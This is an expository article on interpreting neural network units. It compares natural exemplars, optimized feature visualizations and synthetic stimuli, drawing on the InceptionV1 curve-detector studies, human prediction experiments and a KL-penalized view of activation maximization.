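# Interpreting neural networks on off-distribution inputs and on natural data

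## Three kinds of input used to study a network

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the program does well on a collection of examples, but an engineer can learn almost nothing about how the program gets its answers by reading the finished weights. Interpretability research tries to work out how it does so. Much of this research borrows a method from physiologists who study nerve cells. Researchers pick one part of the network, present inputs, and record when that part responds.

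The researcher's conclusions then depend on which inputs were used. The same part of a network can appear to detect one thing in photographs and something else in computer-generated patterns. The two descriptions may be compatible, or one may be wrong about the cases that matter. This problem is most serious for people who inspect a model for behaviour that appears only after its inputs change, because they have to rely on an explanation in conditions where nobody has checked it.

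The simplest part to study is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. In many image networks, one set of weights slides across the whole picture, and the grid of activations it produces is called a channel. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses "unit" for either a neuron or a channel. The word can also cover a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats directions as the basic elements of what a network represents.

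Natural data are photographs or text like those the network was trained on or will receive in use. An input unlike the training data is off-distribution, whether or not someone made it deliberately. For a classifier of holiday photographs, a photo of a beach is natural data and an image of television static is off-distribution.

### Natural exemplars

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large natural dataset and look at the items that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. A person or a language model then describes what they have in common.

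The most strongly activating examples can be unrepresentative, so some researchers add weaker ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each entry, a language model reads up to ten of the most strongly activating texts and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, then writes a description. A second language model uses only that description to predict which other passages activate the entry.

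Exemplars are relevant because they are the kind of input the network handles in practice. They can also reveal that a unit responds to several different things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

The weakness of photographs is that each one contains many things at once. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, the top photographs for a cow unit and for a grass unit can look much the same. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) lists other practical difficulties: how many examples to keep, how to combine them, and how to tell by inspection which part of an example raised the activation. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that people tend to read their own concepts into the examples, and that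 even an arbitrarily chosen direction often yields a set of examples with a plausible theme.

### Feature visualization

Erhan and colleagues pointed out that nothing obliges the search to stay inside the dataset. They treated the input itself as the thing to optimize, and looked for the input of a fixed size that drives a unit's activation as high as possible. The procedure now goes by the names feature visualization and activation maximization, and its core is short:

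1. Fill an image x with random pixel values.
2. Run the network and read off a(x), the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, this gives the rate at which the activation would rise if the pixel's value went up slightly.
4. Move the image a small step in that direction: x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises by much.

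Activation maximization changes the input while keeping the network's weights fixed, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Training uses a similar calculation to change the weights instead of the input.

A unit that adds up its inputs responds more strongly to the same pattern at higher contrast, so the search has to limit the image's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the dataset. They tried nine random starting points per unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most searches for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern.

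The bare procedure works badly on larger image classifiers. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that it produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless texture, though the unit responds to it strongly. They connect these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong. Layers that skip or pool pixels seem to cause part of the problem by imprinting a checkerboard pattern on the gradient.

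One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation for images of an unwanted sort. Total variation, for example, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle but also legitimate edges. The other common remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. A pattern can then grow only if it still activates the unit after the change, and speckle that depends on the exact position of single pixels mostly does not. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps per image. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which further reduced the fine patterns.

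Researchers still use this recipe. Zhu and Cangelosi applied a similar one, with 1,000 steps, to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (the image version of the architecture behind language models), and *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the recipe to directions that represent concepts such as "car" or "building". Other methods add a stronger prior to keep the image natural. For example, *VITAL* (2025) matches the internal statistics of real photographs.

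The argument for optimization is about causes. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains whatever happened to be in front of the camera. Grass that does nothing for a cow unit gets no help from the gradient. (This holds less well once a strong prior has a hand in the picture, because the prior may have supplied the grass.)

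The drawback is that the optimized image lies outside the data distribution. Geirhos and colleagues observe that optimized images usually produce much larger activations than natural ones, and they prove that finding a function's maximum reveals very little about its values elsewhere. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) relay a related criticism, that an image optimized for the maximum can miss things that excite the unit to, say, 70 percent of that maximum.

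A single optimized image can also give the wrong idea of what activates a unit most strongly. For one unit in InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got an image with eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images together, with an objective that also favoured differences among them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

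### Synthetic inputs

A synthetic input follows a rule the experimenter wrote. It may be a curve drawn at a chosen angle, a field of noise, a string of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or a sentence template with the blanks filled in. Its advantage is that the experimenter can control what changes between inputs. For example, they can rotate the curve by ten degrees, keep its colour and thickness the same, and attribute any change in activation to the angle.

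Neuroscientists argued over whether to use synthetic or natural stimuli well before the current work on networks. In *In praise of artifice*, Rust and Movshon (2005) defended bars, gratings and white noise as probes of the primary visual cortex. Natural images have complex internal correlations, so when a cell fires at one of them, it is hard to tell whether the cell responds to a given element or to something that tends to accompany it. Rust and Movshon argued that every major refinement of the standard model of these cells up to then had come from synthetic stimuli, and that natural images were well suited to testing a finished model but poorly suited to building one. In the same issue, Felsen and Dan (2005) took the other side in *A natural approach to studying vision*, noting growing doubt that simple stimulus sets alone could explain how an animal copes with real scenes.

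Rust and Movshon conceded that natural images may be the best or only way to begin studying cells with complex properties and unknown circuitry, because the experimenter does not yet know which factors to vary. The same is true of artificial networks. For example, a researcher has no reason to draw a set of test curves for a unit before suspecting that it has something to do with curves.

Synthetic inputs can also test, with little effort, an explanation that came from another source. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder entry that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, labels as responding to web development instructions. Text that a model wrote to fit this label did not activate the entry. Text written to fit a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its typical objects, activated it strongly. A few synthetic passages were enough to show that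 the original label was too broad.

### A unit small enough to work out by hand

The methods can disagree even when all of them work perfectly. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(x1 + 10·x2) on natural data in which x2 is always 0 and x1 lies between 0 and 1.

On natural data, the activation then equals x1. The highest activation is 1, the exemplars are the items with x1 close to 1, and anyone who studies them will report a detector of x1.

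Feature visualization gives a different result. Wherever the unit is active, its gradient is (1, 10), so each step moves x2 ten times as far as x1. Suppose the search starts from the input (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and an activation of 6.8. Each step adds 0.1 times the gradient, then rescales the input to length 1. The activation rises to 9.2, 9.8 and 10.0, then levels off at √101, about 10.05, for the input (0.0995, 0.995), which points almost entirely along x2. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the unit detects x2.

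Each report is accurate for the inputs it was based on. A synthetic sweep would reconcile them by showing a slope of 1 along x1 and 10 along x2, but only if the experimenter thought to vary x2, and the natural data gives no reason to do so.

Adding a penalty shifts the result of optimization from one answer toward the other. If we subtract 100·x2² from the activation before optimizing, the best input of length 1 becomes roughly (0.999, 0.05), with an activation of about 1.5. This input is again mostly x1, although the unit hasn't changed.

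The weight of 10 is the value the weight had before training began. Ordinary gradient training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and x2 was 0 in every example, so this weight never changed. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a general version of this. When all the training data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, the first-layer weights keep their initial values in the directions perpendicular to it. With high probability, this leaves the network's output steep in those directions, and under further conditions a small push along them flips the classification.

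The toy example is exaggerated. A single starting weight of 10 would be unusual, and in the theorem the steepness comes from many small leftover weights that add up. Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, though 86 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Melamed and colleagues show that using smaller initial weights or penalizing large weights during training reduces the effect.

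### Transfer, and tests of what the network uses

An explanation transfers if it still predicts the network's behaviour on a kind of input it was not derived from. "The activation equals x1" is exact on the toy unit's natural data but wrong by 10 when x2 is 1. "The unit detects x2" does not transfer to natural data, where the activation varies but x2 does not. The unit's formula predicts the activation on both natural and off-distribution inputs.

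Distribution shift is a change between the inputs used to build a network, or an explanation of it, and the inputs the network receives later. Even a small shift can matter. If x2 starts to take the value 0.1, that alone adds 1 to the activation, as much as its whole natural range. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes poor performance under distribution shift as the characteristic limitation of methods that explain a network through its internal parts.

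Knowing what excites a unit still leaves open whether the rest of the network does anything with it. Three techniques bear on this.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations. The researcher labels some inputs, such as true and false sentences, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned a different feature that happens to correlate with the property, which is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends testing probes on out-of-distribution data.

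Ablation replaces an activation with a constant to see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets it to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If x1 is evenly spread, mean ablation holds the toy unit at 0.5 for every input, so any damage to the output comes from the lost variation.

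Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the network with the activation from another. To find where a language model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Cirillo and colleagues did the equivalent with a sound classifier. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one early block of neurons with that block's output from a run on a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed to "vacuum cleaner".

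Patching results also depend on the choice of inputs. Both landmark sentences are in English, so swapping activations between them cannot locate the parts of the network that detect the language. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result supports claims about the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used in the experiment.

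## Curve detectors, where all three kinds of input agree

The most thorough published check of a single explanation concerns ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) concluded that these neurons detect curves. Each one responds to a curved line or boundary at a preferred orientation and responds less as the curve turns away from it, while colour, brightness and texture make little difference. Olah and colleagues estimated the curves' radius at around 60 pixels. The network developed these neurons although it was trained only to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as breeds of dog.

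Researchers disagreed at the time about whether neurons in such a network represent anything a person could name. Curves made a good test case because a short program can draw them, and because the layer, 3b, is close enough to the pixels that one can trace every connection back to them.

The group separated the statement "this neuron detects curves" into four claims. Curves themselves must cause the response, not something that tends to accompany curves. The neuron must respond to many sorts of curve and have no second, unrelated function. The ten neurons together must cover every orientation. No single experiment tests all four claims.

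### Optimized images

Feature visualization produces a curve for each of the ten neurons. It still produces curves when the objective also rewards differences among the images, so there is no sign that a second pattern excites any of the neurons about as much. The images also show smaller preferences for contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and for short lines perpendicular to it, which the group calls combing.

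The images are evidence about what causes the strongest responses. They leave open whether the neuron also responds weakly to something quite different.

### Photographs from the whole range of activations

For the work with photographs, the group focused on one neuron, 3b:379. They recorded its pre-activation, the weighted sum that goes into ReLU. The mean over the dataset was about −200, and the neuron was active in 11 percent of cases. The frequency of positive activations falls exponentially with their size.

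They then drew a fixed number of images from each activation interval of width 100. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves (more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation). The four groups had clearly different activations. The strongest activations came from curves similar to the optimized image, and weakly positive ones from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise flawed. Images with activations near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs. The most negative activations came from opposing curves, which a gallery of natural exemplars would not have included.

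If a neuron's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the fraction of them above a threshold t is e^(−t/m), and that fraction supplies (1 + t/m)·e^(−t/m) of the neuron's total output. For the strongest 1 percent, t is about 4.6m and the share of the output is only about 5.6 percent. The other 94 percent comes from weaker activations, where the inputs could in principle be of a completely different kind.

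Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from those that produce the highest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that changing the activation threshold changes the explanation.

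The evidence that 3b:379 detects curves is also least clear at weaker activations. Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation by its frequency to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of that output. The rest came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated or opposing. The group attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake.

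To check, they asked which part of each image was responsible. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer, 3a, by its weight gives its contribution to the pre-activation. The group then optimized an image to excite the 3a neurons in the same proportions. This mattered for the strongest exemplars, many of which are photographs of clocks, and there the evidence pointed to the curve. It also brought out faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. (After hundreds of curves he had begun to see afterimages, and could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion.)

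This defence is reasonable but not independent, because much of the input from 3a comes from smaller curve and line detectors. A picture assembled from their contributions will tend to contain pieces of curves whatever the photograph shows. Some of the remaining 45 percent may well be labelling error, but it is hard to say how much.

### Rendered curves and rotated photographs

Clear curves are rare in the dataset, and the photographs aren't labeled with each curve's orientation and curvature. The group therefore drew its own curves, varying both, and recorded the activation for each. A plot of a response against a property of the stimulus is called a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience.

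The best drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the optimized image, and raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. Tighter curves excited the neuron over a wider range of orientations, as expected, since a tight arc contains many orientations, a full circle contains all of them, and a nearly straight line contains very few.

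A neuron that responded to any shape with roughly the right orientation might pass these tests, so the group also drew corners. The neuron responded when either arm of the corner lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. Rounding the corner step by step into an arc raised the peak response at every step. The neuron also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. So it responds to some shapes that are not curves, but these responses are continuous with its response to curves and don't look like a separate function. Nobody can take a photograph of a corner and round it by degrees, so photographs alone could not have settled this.

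The drawings also showed that a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. So the description "detects curves at this angle" predicts the broad shape of the tuning curve but can be quite inaccurate for a particular image.

Line drawings are also unlike any of the network's training images. To test orientation on more natural images, the researchers took photographs that excited one of the neurons, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's response rose and fell in a roughly bell-shaped pattern, and as one neuron's response fell, its neighbour's rose. This is evidence that the neurons are rotated versions of one detector, and it comes from images that keep the texture and clutter of real photographs.

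### Weights, and a detector written by hand

All of these tests use particular inputs, so an input nobody tried might also excite the neuron. The weights are the same for every input, so a second cause of firing should be detectable in them.

Layer 3a contains smaller curve detectors, and a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each of them to each full detector in 3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two share an orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve. The 3b neuron in effect adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. When the small detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, which explains why opposing curves in the photographs produced strongly negative values. The next layer uses the 3b neurons to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

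The researchers saw nothing in the weights to suggest that the neurons also fire for something other than curves. But they say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and that their grids combine two successive sets of weights while ignoring a ReLU between them. A rare secondary response could therefore have gone undetected.

A harder test of an explanation is to build a network from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set all of the around 50,000 parameters of an artificial curve-detecting network by hand and ran it on the rendered curves. Its neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the parts a person can describe are enough to detect curves in clean drawings, whereas reading the weights leaves open the possibility that detection depends mainly on the small weights. The artificial network could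 not handle varied colours and textures as the original does, so the explanation of how the network ignores those properties is less complete than the explanation of how it finds the curve.

### What the first study missed

The ten neurons do not quite cover the circle of orientations. Their tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones on the opposite side. Cammarata and colleagues noticed the gaps and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill them.

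Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations from ImageNet photographs, then tested the resulting directions with the same kind of rendered curves. Some directions closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron responded to. One double curve neuron split mainly into a detector for each of its two orientations, plus a leftover direction that still responded to both. When Gorton retrained with a stronger penalty on the number of active entries, the leftover's maximum activation shrank and those of the two simple detectors grew. She describes the work as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

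None of this contradicts the account of the original ten neurons. The first study was limited because every line of evidence began by picking a neuron, and studying that neuron, however carefully, will not reveal a detector spread across several others.

In the latest re-examination, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues go further and question whether the network has separate curve detectors at all. They trained a sparse autoencoder variant whose entries are blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block of 16 directions was active for rendered curves at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop, which they broke down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves carried 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. When they instead fed the block an input containing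 only the once-per-turn wave plus matched noise, the second and third waves each carried about 0.04 percent.

They interpret the neurons and Gorton's directions as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation, with the number of fragments depending on the method. The comparison rules out noise as the source of the extra waves, but it doesn't establish that the continuous description is right. A ring of separate neurons with narrow, bell-shaped tuning would also produce the extra waves, because a narrow bump can't be written as a single once-per-turn wave. The two descriptions may express the same facts in different coordinates, and they agree about what the neurons do when a curve appears.

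Combing remains unexplained. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the short perpendicular lines might reflect wheel spokes and clock markings, help detect fur, or just be a convenient way to wire a curve detector, but they don't favour any of these explanations.

### How far the result generalizes

Similar curve detectors appear in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They also say that all the methods work, with some tweaking, on high-low frequency detectors, a less obvious feature of the early layers. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these neurons, which respond to a boundary between fine detail and smooth texture, a pattern that a program can also draw.

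One layer after 3b, rendered curves can mislead. They make the neuron 4a:406 look like a detector of upward-facing curves with a puzzling extra response at two other angles, but photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The drawings gave accurate measurements but varied the wrong property, so they gave no hint of cups or pans. For a detector of dog heads in a still deeper layer, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from many angles, but acknowledge that such tests become a lot of effort for abstract features. The rotation test also becomes less useful. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that rotated copies of a feature become less prominent in the middle layers, where left-right mirrored pairs are more common.

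Rendered stimuli can test even a final-layer feature if the renderer can control what the feature represents. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving simulated sun and studied the final layer of DINOv3, a recent vision model. They found one block of directions that followed the amount of light on the object and another that followed the amount of shadow. Both were active for all twelve objects. The group picked these blocks by ranking them on how well they followed the lighting, so some of the fit comes from the selection. This test was possible because a renderer can control light exactly. There is no comparable control for "dog breed" or "kitchen", and for most of what the later layers represent, researchers have only photographs and optimized images.

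Even for curves, the full study took months, though Cammarata and colleagues had expected to spend a week on the ten neurons. They argue that most neurons don't need this much work, because an optimized image and a set of natural exemplars, viewed together, usually show a neuron's main function. They had understood the basics of the curve detectors that way at first glance. The detailed study confirmed this for curves, which they had chosen partly because such a study was possible.

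## Whether optimized images or photographs better help people predict a unit

Researchers can compare optimized images with natural exemplars by showing them to people and asking how the unit will respond to an image they haven't seen. Borowski and colleagues were the first to run such a test on units inside a network instead of on its final outputs. They included photographs only as a baseline, and were surprised that people predicted the units' responses better with photographs than with optimized images.

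### Choosing the more activating photograph

In their task, a participant sees two photographs in the middle of a screen, one that activates a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activates it very weakly. A channel's activation is its average over the whole picture. Reference images that strongly activate the channel appear on one side of the photographs, and ones that weakly activate it appear on the other. The participant picks the photograph that belongs with the strongly activating references, a choice that random guessing would get right 50 percent of the time. They then rate their confidence and learn whether they were right.

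The references were either photographs from ImageNet or images optimized with the recipe of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In the first experiment, ten people who knew image networks judged 45 channels, with nine references on each side. They were right 92 percent of the time with photographs and 82 percent with optimized images. Without references they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimized images.

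Lucky guesses raise both scores and narrow the gap between them. If someone knows the answer on a fraction k of the trials and guesses on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this rough measure, people knew the answer on 84 percent of the trials with photographs and 64 percent with optimized images.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number of references. Going from a single strongly activating image to nine references on each side raised accuracy from 73 to 91 percent for photographs, but only from about 65 to 72 percent for optimized images. Extra photographs may have helped more because they show the same feature against different backgrounds, so a viewer can discard whatever they don't share. Accuracy with photographs was nearly the same in both experiments, but accuracy with optimized images was 82 percent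 in the first and 72 percent in the second, so the exact size of the gap between the two image types is uncertain.

Ten of the 23 participants were experts, and they did no better than the others. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were ones that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or Borowski's group had picked because they looked easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher on these channels, but the difference was not significant, and nine channels are too few to rule out a moderate effect of hand-picking. Even on these channels, participants predicted more accurately with photographs than with optimized images.

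### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for optimized images is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, and the two-choice task doesn't really test this. Suppose a channel responds to grass, and its example photographs all show cows in meadows. Someone who mistakes it for a cow detector will still pick the photograph of a cow in a meadow, and the answer will be marked correct.

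Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task in which that mistake matters. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more. Those who mistook the unit for a cow detector would choose the wrong copy whenever one square hid the cow and the other hid the grass.

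The experiment had 323 crowd workers, plus two of the researchers as a check on what a careful participant could achieve. Each crowd worker saw one type of reference:

| References | Accuracy of crowd workers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The two researchers did 1 to 6 points better than the crowd. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well as people with references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible was right 63 percent of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch.

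So optimized images showed no special advantage in revealing causes. But photographs also lost the lead they had in the first task, as one would expect if part of that lead came from matching whole scenes. The change of participants doesn't explain the loss, because the group repeated the earlier task with crowd workers and photographs again helped more. However, the covering task is imprecise, because a square of fixed size often can't hide exactly the part that matters. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects of the two squares differed more. Accuracy with every kind of reference was within 7 points of accuracy with none, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the kinds.

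### Larger, newer and more robust networks

Both studies used InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had mostly tuned feature visualization. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the first task on nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, compared with 6.8 million for InceptionV1, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They drew 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

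With photographs, participants were right about 80 percent of the time whichever network they were judging. Optimized images were less helpful for every network on which the group tried them. The group left out the two vision transformers because they saw no generally accepted method for making optimized images for them. They rejected one published method because it relied on adding large-scale noise, which they saw as effectively a random search for activating images.

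The group tuned the optimization separately for each unit to make sure that it worked on the newer networks. The finished images activated each unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, yet participants did worse with them than with photographs.

The comparison also included a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Optimized images for such networks contain less meaningless texture, and participants did significantly better with them than with optimized images for the ordinary ResNet-50. Photographs were still far more helpful, so meaningless texture seems to explain only part of their advantage.

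### Whether the test favours photographs

Borowski and colleagues raised the objection that participants who had studied strongly activating photographs had an unfair advantage, because the photographs they had to judge were also strongly activating. They replied that explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how units behave on natural inputs. They added that supporters of optimized images often count freedom from natural images as a strength, because it should show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. According to Borowski and colleagues, this precision did not help with natural inputs.

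Part of the objection concerns how extreme the test images were. Borowski's group took the strongly activating test photographs from those ranked 91st to 110th of 50,000 by activation, so they were almost as extreme as the references. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the references but used less extreme test images for two networks. With test images at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance. So the advantage of photographs over optimized images does not depend on using the most strongly activating test images.

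In the same experiment, accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply when the test images came from the 99th percentile of activations, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. The activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, which suggests that the weaker test images did not belong to a second function of the unit that the references could not have shown. People who have seen a unit's strongest exemplars seem to know rather little about what it does when it is less strongly activated.

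The reply is less conclusive on the other part of the objection, that the test images were photographs. It reasonably describes what most users need, but it doesn't show that photographs give the better account of the unit. The experiments measured only how well explanations from the two sources help people predict responses to photographs. Explanations from optimized images partly transferred to photographs, but none of these experiments tested whether explanations from photographs transfer to rendered shapes, optimized images or other off-distribution inputs.

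An optimized image can also suggest an explanation that is hard to see in the exemplars. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, optimized images for units inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. For one sparse autoencoder entry, they got coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The natural exemplars shared no object or texture, and the researchers say the diagonal layout was not clear from the exemplars alone. Once they knew what to look for, they could see the layout in every exemplar.

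This evidence is weaker than a prediction test. The two researchers judged the pictures themselves, and the optimization pushed the entry's activation to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. The search also needed a starting picture, because without one it produced noise for every unit they tried. They made that picture by artificially amplifying the same entry while the model generated an image, and amplifying this entry already produced strokes. Shapes drawn at different angles would be a good check on the diagonal explanation.

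### The trade-off between activation and naturalness

If unnatural images are hard to use, one response is to keep the optimization but add a penalty for moving away from natural data. A short calculation shows the effect of this penalty.

Let p(x) be the probability of an image x in natural data and a(x) the unit's activation on it. Instead of one best image, look for a distribution q from which to draw example images. The images should activate the unit, and q should stay close to p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are the same, and grows as q favours images that are rare in p. With a price b > 0 on each unit of divergence, the quantity to maximize is

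J(q) = E_q[a(x)] − b · KL(q‖p),

where E_q means the average over images drawn from q. Now define a candidate,

q*(x) = p(x) · exp(a(x)/b) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a(x) = b · log(q*(x)/p(x)) + b · log Z. Substituting this into J, the terms in p cancel and leave

J(q) = b · log Z − b · KL(q‖q*).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique best distribution.

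When b is very large, exp(a(x)/b) is close to 1 for every image, so q* nearly matches the natural data distribution p. As b approaches zero, the exponential dominates p and q* concentrates on the images with the highest available activations, as in pure optimization. An unusual image x′ is more probable under q* than an ordinary image x when its activation exceeds that of x by more than b · log(p(x)/p(x′)).

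For example, suppose 99 percent of natural images leave a unit at 0 and 1 percent are good exemplars with an activation of 5. A strange pattern that occurs once in a trillion images drives it to 15. The share of each in q* is then:

| b | Images with activation 0 | Good exemplars | Strange pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4% | 1.6% | almost none |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 92.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | almost none | 0.003% | 99.997% |

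The useful range of b can be narrow. If a unit's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m, as those of the curve detector 3b:379 roughly did, then reweighting by exp(a/b) gives another exponential distribution with mean b·m/(b − m). The average activation is twice the original at b = 2m and 11 times the original at b = 1.1m. When b is below m, the reweighted distribution has no finite mean, and only the limits on pixel values stop the activation from growing.

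Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive the same distribution from a slightly different starting point. They look for the q closest to the natural data distribution p among those whose average activation reaches a chosen level, and their multiplier β corresponds to 1/b. They also use this framework to criticize natural exemplars. Keeping only images above an activation threshold gives the distribution closest to p if every image has to pass. But for rare features, most of the images that pass do so narrowly, so a small change in the threshold can replace much of the set. They prove that, for the same average activation, the smooth reweighting stays at least as close to p as the cutoff does.

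### Methods that keep optimized images natural

Nobody can write down p for photographs, so each method uses a substitute. The lightest is MACO, introduced by Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The researchers found that the older method, applied to a vision transformer, produces images with much more energy in fine patterns than photographs have. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so this fixes the picture's general texture but lets the network determine most of its content.

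To test MACO with people, Fel and colleagues adapted the covering task for 174 participants and three networks. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO's images as with no images, and about 1.9 times as high as with the older recipe. These figures are for images without an optional mask that hides unimportant regions. The older recipe was not significantly better than showing no images. All the units were outputs for named classes such as "broccoli" or "peacock", which are easier to picture than a channel in the middle of a network. The study had no condition with photographs.

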